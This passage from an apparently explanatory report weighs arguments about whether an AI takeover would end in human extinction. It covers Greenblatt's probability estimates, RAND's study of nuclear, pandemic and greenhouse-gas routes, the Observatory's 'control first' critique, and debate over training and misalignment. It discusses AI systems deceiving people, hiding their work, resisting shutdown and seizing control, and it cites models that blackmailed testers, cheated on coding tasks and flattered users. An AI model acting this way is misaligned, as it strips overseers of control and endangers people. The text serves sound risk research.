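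Several gradual scenarios would not end in extinction even if they happened as described. Jedlička describes one by Krook, in which people slowly and irreversibly lose their autonomy, and another by Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses permanently. In this report's terms, Krook's scenario ends in disempowerment and Kasirzadeh's in civilizational collapse.

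Either of these could lead to extinction only if something also took food from people who don't depend on the market. A family that eats what it grows can survive high bread prices, but it will starve if somebody takes its land, poisons its water or changes its climate. Machines would have to do this everywhere, including to their former owners, with no human institution able to stop them. At that point AI systems would hold effectively all power, however slowly they got it, and people's survival would depend on whether those systems would bother to spare them.

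### What sparing people would cost

In his reply to Soares's essay, Christiano complains that Soares never says how much an AI would gain by killing people. He guesses the gain is between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources the AI could eventually have. He thinks an AI takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but puts the chance closer to 50% than 99%.

Both sides agree that an AI expanding as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. To avoid this, it would have to slow down or protect people from the damage, and Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. A month matters very little to an AI that plans to settle other galaxies. If the galaxies now within reach become unreachable over roughly ten billion years, a month is less than a hundred-billionth of that time. Christiano calls the energy in Earth's living matter a rounding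 error compared with even the loss from a month's delay.

He also thinks a strong AI could protect itself from people using few resources. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests giving every human several superintelligent guards, which would still use far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. This responds directly to Soares's worry that people would build a rival superintelligence if the first one let them live. But it assumes that the AI already has a vast civilization, because an AI that controls only a few data centres and factories can't yet spare guards for everyone.

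Sparing people would take so few of an AI's resources that a very weak preference could decide whether it did so. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would willingly spend far more than that on things most of them care little about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He doubts anyone can be confident that an AI would have no comparable concern for the civilization that created it. But a weak preference could also work against us, since an AI that slightly disliked people would need just as few resources to remove them.

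Greenblatt develops the argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, the non-profit AI safety organisation where he works. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. It would probably use well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems will eventually have available.

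People might survive but lose almost everything else. Protecting the whole planet would take more resources than keeping people alive on it, so an AI with very little concern for them might boil the oceans and keep people in shelters. Scanning their brains and running the copies on computers would take even less, which Greenblatt thinks might be about a trillionth of the available resources. He counts this as survival only if people consent or would be fine with it on reflection.

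Greenblatt gives two reasons why an AI might have the motivation needed to spare people. Its training might leave it with some concern for them, or someone else, such as an alien civilization it meets later, might offer it something in exchange for keeping them alive. He also includes "acausal trade", a proposed form of cooperation between parties who can't communicate, in which each does something the other values because it predicts that the other will do the same in return.

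Soares finds these sources of hope fairly implausible, though he doesn't claim high confidence that they would fail. In the comments on his essay, he agrees that an AI might save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. But he says people who ask why an AI would kill us usually want to know whether it would leave us alone, not whether it might sell us to an alien zoo. The disagreement is partly about what counts as death, and it affects the estimates because Greenblatt counts some of these outcomes as survival.

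### When slight concern would fail

An impatient AI would lose much more from a delay. If each year of waiting halved the value it placed on a result, it would lose about 5.6% of everything it wanted by waiting a month, more than fifty million times a billionth. Greenblatt adds that impatience makes a takeover less likely. An AI that cares mostly about the near future gains less from conquering the galaxy and has more reason to accept a deal with people now.

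Competition between AI systems could have the same effect even if all of them were patient. If two AIs of equal size both double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with a third of the total instead of half. Both would gain almost nothing from racing in the long run, but neither can safely slow down alone. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. The AIs could avoid it by agreeing to slow down together, if they could check that the others kept to the agreement.

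Soares doesn't expect long struggles of this kind, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, one of the main obstacles to sparing people disappears, and the case for extinction depends even more on the AI being completely indifferent.

An AI might also slightly prefer that people survive, yet never get round to building the shelters. Greenblatt points out that people and organisations are bad at acting on things they care about only very slightly, even when this would take few resources, because somebody still has to organise the work. He considers such a failure by an AI plausible but unlikely, since an AI carrying out an enormous industrial expansion may be better able to handle small tasks.

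An AI's slight concern for people would do little to prevent deaths during a takeover. A weak AI may need to kill many people to be sure of winning, or carry out threats to make others give in. Failed takeover attempts could kill many more. But an AI that temporarily needs human allies has a reason to keep the death toll low.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt turns these considerations into probabilities, assuming that misaligned AI has already taken over. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive. If it does, he gives around a 20% chance that the motivation isn't enough, for reasons such as impatience or competition. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives a 68%, or roughly 70%, chance that the motivation exists and is enough.

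He also puts the chance that the AI cares much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources on people, at perhaps 30%. That would overcome many of the obstacles, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%, which raises the result to about 72%. Some AIs might not want rapid industrial growth, which improves the odds a little. He concludes that there is about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

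| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Greenblatt's wider estimate for the same cause |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| An active wish to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, assuming that industry does not kill everyone | About 25% of people die on average, on the same assumption |

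Because humans feature so heavily in its training data, an AI could end up with a strange preference about them that makes it actively want to kill them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific.

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to about 25%. Adding them slightly overstates the total, because the 5% applies only to the cases in which industry leaves survivors. If we treat the 4% in the same way, the chance that humanity survives all three causes is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 77.5%, which leaves about a 22.5% chance of extinction. This difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

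To find the expected number of deaths, Greenblatt supposes that around 35% of people would die on average in the 75% of cases without extinction. The expected toll is then 25% + 75% × 35%, or just over 51% of people alive at the time. This figure averages very different outcomes, so it doesn't mean that he expects half the population to die in any particular takeover.

All these figures are his guesses, and he describes the Redwood Research notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. His earlier comments on Soares's essay show how easily such estimates change. He first gave a 50% chance that an AI that had taken over would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone, which implies about a 33% chance of extinction. He later lowered the 50% to about 20%, which limits the chance of extinction to at most about 20%. The notes' figure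 of 25% lies between that limit and the earlier 33%.

The result depends most on the 85% chance that the AI would care even a little. One reader who replied to the notes shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but put that chance no higher than 10–15%. With that range and the rest of the calculation unchanged, small motivations would save people only about 9–13% of the time, instead of 72%, and industry would kill a large fraction of humanity in nearly nine cases out of ten. The disagreement between a 25% chance of extinction and near-certainty comes mostly from this one guess about the AI's motives, and nobody has a good way to measure the motives of a system that doesn't exist yet.

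Greenblatt defines extinction as every human being dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires their minds without informed consent so that they are effectively someone else, even if their bodies are alive. People who agree to become software don't count as dead. Readers therefore can't simply use his figure as the chance that no biological humans would remain.

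### Slight caring and slight shares

An AI might care slightly about people without being willing to spend a small share of its resources on them, because a small share could still be a huge amount. If the AI could reach a billion galaxies, leaving people a billionth of them would mean giving up a whole galaxy.

Suppose that the AI values each galaxy at 1,000 points and human survival at 10 points, and that it adds them up. It prefers a universe with people to an otherwise identical universe without them. But if saving people requires giving up a galaxy, it would lose 1,000 points to gain 10, so it lets them die. The same is true even if it already has a trillion galaxies, because one more is still worth 1,000 points.

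The result changes if each additional galaxy matters less to the AI than the one before. Suppose the value of owning *g* galaxies is the natural logarithm of *g*, so that doubling the number always adds the same amount. An AI with a billion galaxies then loses only about a billionth of a unit of value by giving one up, and it would spare people if it valued their survival more than that. Greenblatt's argument works for an AI of this kind, or for one that sets aside a fixed share of its wealth for minor concerns, but it fails for an AI that values every additional galaxy equally, however many it has.

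A defender of the argument can say that "small motivation" was always supposed to mean a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however large that is in absolute terms. Most people wouldn't destroy an inhabited planet to gain one extra galaxy, even if they had no special love for its inhabitants. They feel it would be wrong to kill beings who already exist and want to live. An AI trained largely on human writing might pick up a similar attitude.

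This answers the logical objection, but it makes the 85% harder to defend. The AI now needs a kind of concern that doesn't weaken as the AI becomes immensely rich. Humans are the only clear example of a species with such concerns, and they don't always act on them when weaker animals are in the way. Such concerns also might not survive in an AI that redesigns itself.

The AI might instead care slightly about something that only resembles human welfare. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares compares this to people who preserve nature but change it deeply to suit their own taste or to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI that valued "something like people" might replace us with creatures it liked better. Soares thinks this kind of slight concern is moderately likely, but he doesn't count replacing us with such creatures as human survival.

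### Negotiated settlements

Even an AI that cared nothing for people might spare them if it had more to gain from a deal than from a fight. War destroys things both sides want, so two rational opponents can usually find a way to divide those things that leaves both better off than fighting would.

Let the resources in dispute be worth 1. Suppose the AI would win a fight with probability *p* and the fight would cost it *c*. Fighting is then worth *p* − *c* to the AI, while a deal that leaves people a share *s* is worth 1 − *s*. The AI does better to accept the deal as long as

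*s* < (1 − *p*) + *c*

If the AI has a 90% chance of winning a war and would lose 5% of the total by fighting, it should be willing to leave people up to 15%. If it later becomes 99.99% sure of winning and would lose only 0.01%, the most it should offer falls to 0.02%. People can negotiate a good settlement only while they can still do serious damage. A deal therefore differs from the mercy Greenblatt describes, and his definition of takeover excludes an AI that gets its power through trade and largely keeps its promises.

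A tiny share of the AI's resources might not support everyone, at least at first. Eight billion people living at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, would take up around 4% of the world's land, and farming now uses about a third of it. Feeding humanity would take a negligible part of the galaxy's resources but a substantial part of Earth's, which are all the AI has when the bargaining starts. An agreement that kept only a few million people alive would prevent extinction, but almost everyone would still die.

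Rational opponents sometimes fight because they disagree about who would win. A superintelligence could settle that disagreement by showing people what it can do, but it would then lose the advantage of surprise. It might also have to cause harm to make the demonstration convincing. Humanity would not negotiate as one rational party either, and some governments might accept terms that others regarded as surrender.

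The hardest problem is making the agreement last. An AI that keeps growing will eventually be able to break the agreement and lose almost nothing, and people know this when they sign it. They could ask for a guarantee, such as a system that automatically destroys valuable equipment if the AI attacks, but a superintelligence may find a way to disable it. Unless a guarantee still works after people have lost their other sources of power, the agreement protects them only as long as the AI wants to keep it.

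## The case that killing every human is very hard

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded that it would be extremely hard for an AI to kill everyone, but they could not rule it out. Lathrop and Moon had both worked on RAND's earlier assessment of global catastrophic risks (RAND 2024), Lathrop on AI and Moon on nuclear war.

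### How the team tested the claim

The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer's reason, given in Scientific American, is that people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered for an AI to wipe out with any tool it might have. A single convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, so the team tried to build one. They examined how an AI might use each of three dangers commonly called existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change) to kill everyone.

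Vermeer's team was testing only whether an AI could cause human extinction, so they gave their imaginary AI that aim and set aside the argument about motives. Vermeer says that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%, and that his team doubted such figures were much use to policymakers. They looked for physical and practical obstacles instead.

Vermeer admits that he began the project as a sceptic, more worried about pandemics and nuclear war than about AI. His colleagues don't all agree with him. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* describes a panel discussion among four RAND researchers. Welburn and Kalra thought AI did not currently pose an irreversible threat, and Kalra pointed to human resilience. Boudreaux and Alstott thought AI did threaten humanity's future, though they did not mean only extinction.

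### Nuclear weapons

The RAND report considers three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might build AI into its own launch decisions. An AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, using political disinformation or false technical data. Or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons through computer networks, if safeguards were weak. The report found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes it at length.

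That verdict means that even the worst nuclear war would probably leave survivors, not that AI couldn't start one. Nine countries own a little over 12,000 warheads, and Vermeer supposes that an AI somehow launches them all.

A nuclear attack with 12,000 warheads could not hit everyone directly. If each warhead destroyed everything within 6 kilometres, without overlap, together they would cover about 1.4 million square kilometres, less than 1% of Earth's land. An attacker would aim at cities, so far more than 1% of people would die, but billions live elsewhere.

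Fallout spreads much further than blast, but Vermeer says there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. Crops and pasture cover roughly 48 million square kilometres, so if the warheads were spread evenly, there would be one for every 4,000 square kilometres, about the area of Rhode Island. Fallout also decays quickly. A standard civil-defence rule is that radiation falls to a tenth for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth of what it was after one hour.

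The greater danger to distant survivors is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests around the world. Vermeer argues that even if an AI targeted the places with the most fuel to burn, it would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. But that impact wiped out about three-quarters of all species, including nearly every large land animal, so a smaller disaster might still kill every human. Humans have better prospects than the dinosaurs mainly because they can store food, fish, move, and grow crops under artificial light. It is uncertain how many could do these things after a full nuclear war, and Vermeer says only that extinction would "probably" not follow.

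*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise regards a catastrophic nuclear winter as unlikely even after a full exchange with today's arsenals, but much more likely if the arsenals were orders of magnitude bigger. RAND's nuclear result therefore depends on the stockpile staying near its present size. The destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s, and an AI with a large industry of its own could greatly enlarge today's arsenals, although a build-up on such a scale would be very hard to hide.

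### Disease

Vermeer's team took disease more seriously. They thought a disease that kills nearly everyone it infects was probably achievable in principle, and that an AI could help it reach most of the world quickly. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The AI would then have to find and kill the survivors by other means, when most of the people who maintain its power supply were dead.

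The RAND report says an AI would also need help from people or generally capable robots. RAND could not determine whether an AI-made pandemic was a likely extinction risk, and did not rule it out.

### Greenhouse gases

An AI could not end the species by speeding up ordinary climate change, in Vermeer's view, because people would move to wherever they could still live, if necessary to the poles. The physics of carbon dioxide supports him. Its warming effect weakens as it builds up, so that each doubling of the concentration adds about the same amount of warming. With the usual central estimate of 3°C per doubling, the long-run warming is roughly

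ΔT ≈ 3°C × log₂(C / C₀)

where C is the concentration of carbon dioxide and C₀ is its level before industry, about 280 parts per million. Warming of 12°C would take four doublings, to about 4,500 parts per million, which is more than ten times today's level.

But some other gases trap far more heat per tonne and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of them would heat the planet until nowhere was habitable. That is less than the mass of plastic people make each year and around 1% of the mass of carbon dioxide they emit.

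In a passage that The Sociable quotes, the authors called this kind of geoengineering "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They did not declare the hypothesis false because they were unsure what AI would contribute. The danger comes from the chemical industry, and people with the same factories could cause the same disaster without AI.

The main protection is the amount of gas required. An AI would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale while hiding the work, its purpose and its effects on the atmosphere. People have detected much smaller operations. In 2018 scientists noticed that the concentration of a banned ozone-depleting gas was falling more slowly than expected, and worked out that somebody was emitting about 13,000 extra tonnes a year, much of which they later traced to eastern China. Three hundred megatons is more than 20,000 times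 as much. Nobody could miss a release of that size, but detecting it afterwards might not help, since there is no known way to quickly remove such a gas from the whole atmosphere, so people would have to find the factories before the gas was released.

### The four requirements

From the three cases, the team drew up four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

1. It would need the aim of causing extinction, because it would have to get past many obstacles and keep going after the first disaster.
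2. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It would need to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and to hide what it was doing long enough to succeed.
4. It would need to keep working without people, since the last survivors would still be alive when society collapsed.

The authors concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Vermeer accepts that somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Today's systems fall short of them. Axios reported in September 2026 that AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before people could lose control of it. It also noted that some AI agents had already acted autonomously and maliciously.

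Some sceptics think an AI's need for people is enough to rule out human extinction. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments on each side of the debate, includes a speaker who expects superintelligence to arrive before machines can maintain themselves. On this view, if civilization then collapsed, the AI would stop running and some humans would survive. This gives an AI a good reason not to attack early, but it protects people much less from an AI that understands the problem and waits, as the AIs in the Sable story and AI 2027 do.

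The claim that an AI would have to intend extinction is more doubtful. Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. In the greenhouse case, the team's reason is that someone would have to deliberately hide production on that scale from human observers. But that assumes the observers could still stop it. In the by-product scenarios, machine industry ruins the climate after people have lost the power to interfere, so the AI would not need to hide anything or want to kill anyone. None of RAND's three cases covers that situation, so although the team showed that an AI trying to kill everyone would need persistence, it did not rule out extinction without intent.

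### Time to respond

RAND also found that the threats it examined would unfold slowly enough for people to respond. Building chemical plants and heating a planet both take time. A pandemic moves faster, but the AI would still have to hunt for isolated communities afterwards, and they would know they were in danger.

The finding applies only to these three technologies. In the strike Yudkowsky describes in *AGI Ruin*, everyone dies in the same second, so there would be no time to respond once it began. In a slower attack, people would still need an effective response. Cappelen, in *AI Survival Stories*, treats the ability to detect and disable dangerous systems as one of four ways humanity might survive, so hoping for such a response is reasonable, but it depends on institutions as well as physics.

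Later RAND work shows how hard it could be to respond to an AI attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise that Vermeer helped to write up. Participants played senior American officials advising on a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who or what was behind the attack before deciding what to do.

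*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts against an AI that has already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight it. Vox explains that people consider such measures because current models already run in several data centres at once and a rogue AI could copy itself to many more, so stopping it might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. Vermeer complained to Vox that people present these wild options as if they were viable. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds that researchers have worked extensively on preventing loss of control but very little on what to do after it happens.

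### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

A month after RAND published its report, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns for more attention to such risks, replied that the report contained two mistakes.

The Observatory objected that the report studied only nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, and gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to those three methods. It argued that by choosing them, the researchers were trying to predict the plan of something vastly smarter than they were.

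The other was to assume that an AI has to kill everyone to win. Conquerors seldom do that. They show enough strength, and destroy enough of the other side's ability to resist, that everyone else gives up. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered because the Dutch thought further resistance was pointless. By this count, the attackers had to kill only about 0.01% of the population to gain control. An AI might need even less force if it could shape what people believed through the media, or hack banks and pay people to work for it. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

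The Observatory also pointed out that the full report expresses more concern than Vermeer's article about it. The report says that deception of leaders and unauthorised control of weapons pose a serious risk of nuclear war, though RAND doesn't expect such a war to kill everyone. It also says that various human actors could plausibly carry out an attack with a new disease in future. The Observatory approved of RAND's decision to study what AI could do instead of what it would want, but asked RAND to redo the analysis.

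### What a study of three methods can rule out

RAND's approach works well for methods with a known physical limit, however intelligent the attacker is. A superintelligence with 12,000 warheads would still be limited by that number. It could choose better targets, but RAND already allowed for very good targeting. As long as the stockpile stays about the same size, a superintelligence could do little more than other attackers to make a nuclear war cause human extinction.

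The study can't establish as much about methods it left out, such as the weaponised drones the size of a large beetle and the self-copying machines with no natural predators discussed in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) correctly warns against treating a threat as improbable because it is hard to conceive of, but that difficulty isn't a reason to consider the threat probable either.

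A failed search is evidence that no workable method exists, and the evidence is stronger if the search was more likely to find one. Suppose you initially think there is a 50% chance that a workable method exists. If RAND's team would have had a one-in-three chance of finding it, their failure should lower your estimate to 40%. If they would have had a 90% chance, it should fall to about 9%. Someone who thinks an AI would mostly use familiar technology can reasonably learn a lot from the RAND report, while someone who expects it to invent new technology can reasonably learn very little.

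RAND's best answer to the Observatory is that most of the obstacles to extinction depend on how people live and respond rather than on the weapon. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across the many environments they live in, and leave the rest unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it. An unknown weapon would have to meet the same conditions as a known one. But ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that some possible catastrophes are too large for humans to avoid or defend against at present, so these conditions make extinction hard but not impossible.

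The hypothesis is also easy to defend because it is about whether AI is "conclusively" an extinction threat. A scenario could fall short of that standard and still have a worrying chance of happening, so failing to find a conclusive threat would not show that the risk is acceptably low.

The authors acknowledge that testing the methods one at a time also limits their results. They write that a capable adversary might realistically combine several. A disease, for example, would not need to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. They add that a small, weakened population could die out in the next natural disaster, even if it was large enough to recover in good conditions.

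Combining methods helps an attacker less than simple multiplication suggests. If two attacks each left one person in a thousand alive, independently of each other, the population would fall from 8 billion to 8 million and then to 8,000. In practice, the two attacks would probably miss many of the same people. A remote island with its own food is far from the targets of a nuclear war and can also close its harbour to keep out a disease. The second attack would therefore leave more than 8,000 people alive, unless the AI designed it to reach the survivors of the first.

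### Whether control comes first

The Observatory's second argument is stronger, and the history of the occupied Netherlands supports it better than the bombing of Rotterdam alone. About 140,000 Jews lived in the country before the war. After the surrender, the occupiers registered, isolated and deported them with the help of Dutch officials and police, and more than 100,000 died. Bombing could not have singled them out in this way. A regime that controls the records, the food and the police can kill a far greater share of a population than an army attacking from outside.

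A superintelligence that governed a country could reach the last survivors much more easily, but it would still have to find them. Thousands of Dutch Jews survived the German occupation in hiding, even though the Netherlands is small, flat and crowded. The occupation lasted only five years and relied on human police, so a machine government with no deadline could search more thoroughly.

The example is less convincing as evidence that an AI could gain control easily. Germany conquered the Netherlands with a large army, which was already deep inside the country when the bombing killed 1,150 people on the fifth day of the invasion. An AI that wanted a similar surrender would first need forces that could make further resistance look hopeless. The Dutch government also escaped to London and kept fighting, and the Allies eventually drove the Germans out. A global takeover would be harder to reverse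 because there would be no allies outside it, but it would also have to succeed against every major power, including several with nuclear weapons.

People also surrender because they expect to live. If the Dutch had believed that the Germans would kill them all, they would have had little reason to stop fighting. An AI that meant to kill everyone eventually would still have to deceive people about this until they could no longer resist.

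Set against RAND's four requirements, "control first" relaxes some and keeps others:

| What the AI needs | If it attacks everyone directly | If it takes control first |
|---|---|---|
| An aim to cause extinction | From the start | Later, or never if people die as a by-product |
| Control of physical systems | Enough to carry out the attack | Enough to defeat or deter every major power |
| Human help and concealment | Until the attack can no longer fail | Until people can no longer resist |
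| Survival without people | Soon after the attack begins | Only when it no longer wants human workers |
| A way to reach isolated survivors | Before its own support fails | At any time |

If the AI takes over first, it has little difficulty killing the last few communities and little need to run without people from the first day. Much of the difficulty then lies in the takeover, because the AI has to control far more of the physical world while billions of people are alive and able to oppose it.

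The total chance of extinction is the chance of a takeover times the chance that a takeover ends in extinction, plus the chance of extinction without a takeover. Suppose RAND is right about direct attacks, and there is only a 0.1% chance that an AI kills everyone without a takeover. Suppose also that a takeover has a 10% chance of happening and, following Greenblatt's rough estimate, a 25% chance of ending in extinction. The total is then about 2.6%, nearly all of it from the takeover. If the chance of a takeover were 1%, the total would be about 0.35%. In both cases, a better estimate of how hard it is to take over would change the total more than a better estimate of how hard it is to attack everyone directly.

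Experts also disagree about how hard it would be to defend against a superintelligence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about designing practical safeguards for American infrastructure. The essay's own title calls the work difficult but worth attempting. If such defences worked, they would protect people from a misaligned AI and also from an obedient one used by a hostile state or a company trying to seize power, but nobody has tested them against a superintelligence.

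The two sides recommend different policies. Vermeer rejects a halt to AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research, all of which would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone. The Observatory considers it irresponsible to wait and see. If extinction came only after a takeover, most of Vermeer's measures would help only while people still controlled them, because an AI that governed the world could rebuild the weapons, lift the restrictions and switch off the surveillance.

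## The case that the scenarios rest on unproven premises

Vermeer's team assumed that an AI had a hostile aim and asked whether it could kill everyone. Other critics dispute earlier steps in the argument. They doubt that ability turns into power, that training produces dangerous goals, or that developers will get no chance to learn from smaller failures. Most were responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, and several still think AI is very dangerous.

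### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the best-known alternative view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a technology like electricity or the internet, which transforms society but can stay under human control. Like Sienicki and Sienicki, they distinguish a system's capabilities from its power to change the world.

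Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to gain such power slowly, as institutions adopt it. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates their three stages. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. By this count, most advances in generative AI so far are inventions, and diffusion is still a distant goal. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan adds that a big gap separates models from products, and that testing a model doesn't tell us whether a product is useful.

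In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) make the related complaint that speculative writing on AGI treats the technology like the alchemists' universal solvent, as if it would simply dissolve human institutions.

Slow diffusion would offer a great deal of protection against gradual displacement. If machine firms need decades to spread through the economy, voters and courts have that long to decide who may own farmland. Slow diffusion offers much less protection against a covert strike, which requires only one system with access to the right places. The first organisation to adopt a new AI system is usually the company that built it, and in AI 2027 the AI gains its influence there and in government, long before it has replaced most workers.

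*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that gradual effects would not show that AI is like earlier technologies, because a technology's effects might be gradual at first and still end up unlike anything a tool has done before.

The journalist Kelsey Piper agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say, including their view of how powerful a superintelligence would be. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, she compares people who hope to contain one to five-year-olds planning a cookie raid. Small children who lie to one parent about what the other said don't realise that their parents can text each other, or which clues will give them away, such as superglue on their hands.

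Besides being cleverer than their child, parents own the house, hold the money and are strong enough to pick the child up. Like the chess analogy, the comparison ignores how little a new AI system starts with. It works better as a warning that people will overlook how a cleverer opponent could acquire such advantages.

In the Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) also points out that by the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of highly competent AI agents, and some could help stop any single system from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, and that the agents might collude. Kraus replies that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. His argument is more plausible if the agents come from different developers and have different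 faults, because a billion copies of one misaligned model would probably fail in the same way at the same time.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make the harshest criticism of the book. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, so they have a commercial interest in AI development not being halted. That is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't make the claims wrong.

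Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence. The chapter on why AI would be misaligned contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company training an AI called Mink. Barnett and his co-authors find effectively no research on real systems in it. They ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about weaker systems, and don't require an unfriendly superintelligence to be observed first.

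The book's online supplement lists some things AI models have actually done. They have blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users excessively and encouraged delusions, and one praised Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is what they would expect if training gives AI systems alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is recognisably human, and also rare.

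Even if they are right, human-like motives in a superintelligence would not rule out a takeover, since people with ordinary human motives have seized countries and killed millions. But a system with such motives would be more likely to have at least some concern for people, and Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction depends mostly on that concern.

The two sides also disagree about what friendly behaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it weak evidence, because companies train their models repeatedly until they act friendly. Barnett and colleagues say one could dismiss anybody's behaviour this way. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

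We trust the colleague partly because we have met many people and know that hardly any of them poison their colleagues. We have no such experience with superintelligent machines. The colleague also hasn't gone through a process that rewarded every appearance of generosity, whatever the motive.

Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good goals when a model is better at deception. Suppose a model is equally likely to have good or bad goals, and that a model with good goals would pass a long series of tests 99% of the time. If a model with bad goals would pass 90% of the time because it has learned what testers want, a pass raises the probability of good goals only from 50% to about 52%. If it would reveal its bad goals so often that it passed only 30% of the time, a pass raises the probability to about 77%.

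Defenders of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) reject the claim that it ignores real systems. In the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, one of them points to the book's many examples of safeguards that failed in situations unlike those the models were trained on. These examples make the theory testable. If training in a few settings reliably controlled much more capable models in very different settings, including ones where they could gain by misbehaving, that would count against the theory. Barnett and colleagues' complaint would still apply if Yudkowsky and Soares stated this prediction only after seeing the results. Barnett and colleagues accuse them of having done this for years, since neither foresaw that language models would be so easy to make friendly.

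### Evolution and training

Much of the book's case for misalignment rests on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had surviving children, yet people ended up liking ice cream and using contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares think training will likewise give an AI goals that its developers didn't choose and couldn't have predicted.

Barnett and colleagues think the analogy between evolution and AI training fails because natural selection acts only on genes, which contain none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, whereas the brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections. Gradient descent, which developers use to train AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. In their view, it is more like how a child learns. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest, for example,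 will probably condemn it too. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, test the results and make changes.

These are good reasons to expect a closer fit between training and behaviour than evolution achieved, but they don't guarantee that the fit will be close enough. Gradient descent can adjust every connection, but it does so based on what the system does in training, where two systems with different goals may behave the same way. Researchers trained the coin-collecting agent described earlier in this direct way, and it still learned to go to a place instead of collecting the coin. A child, unlike an AI system, also starts with a human brain, which already disposes it to care what other people think.

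### Whether an AI would want anything

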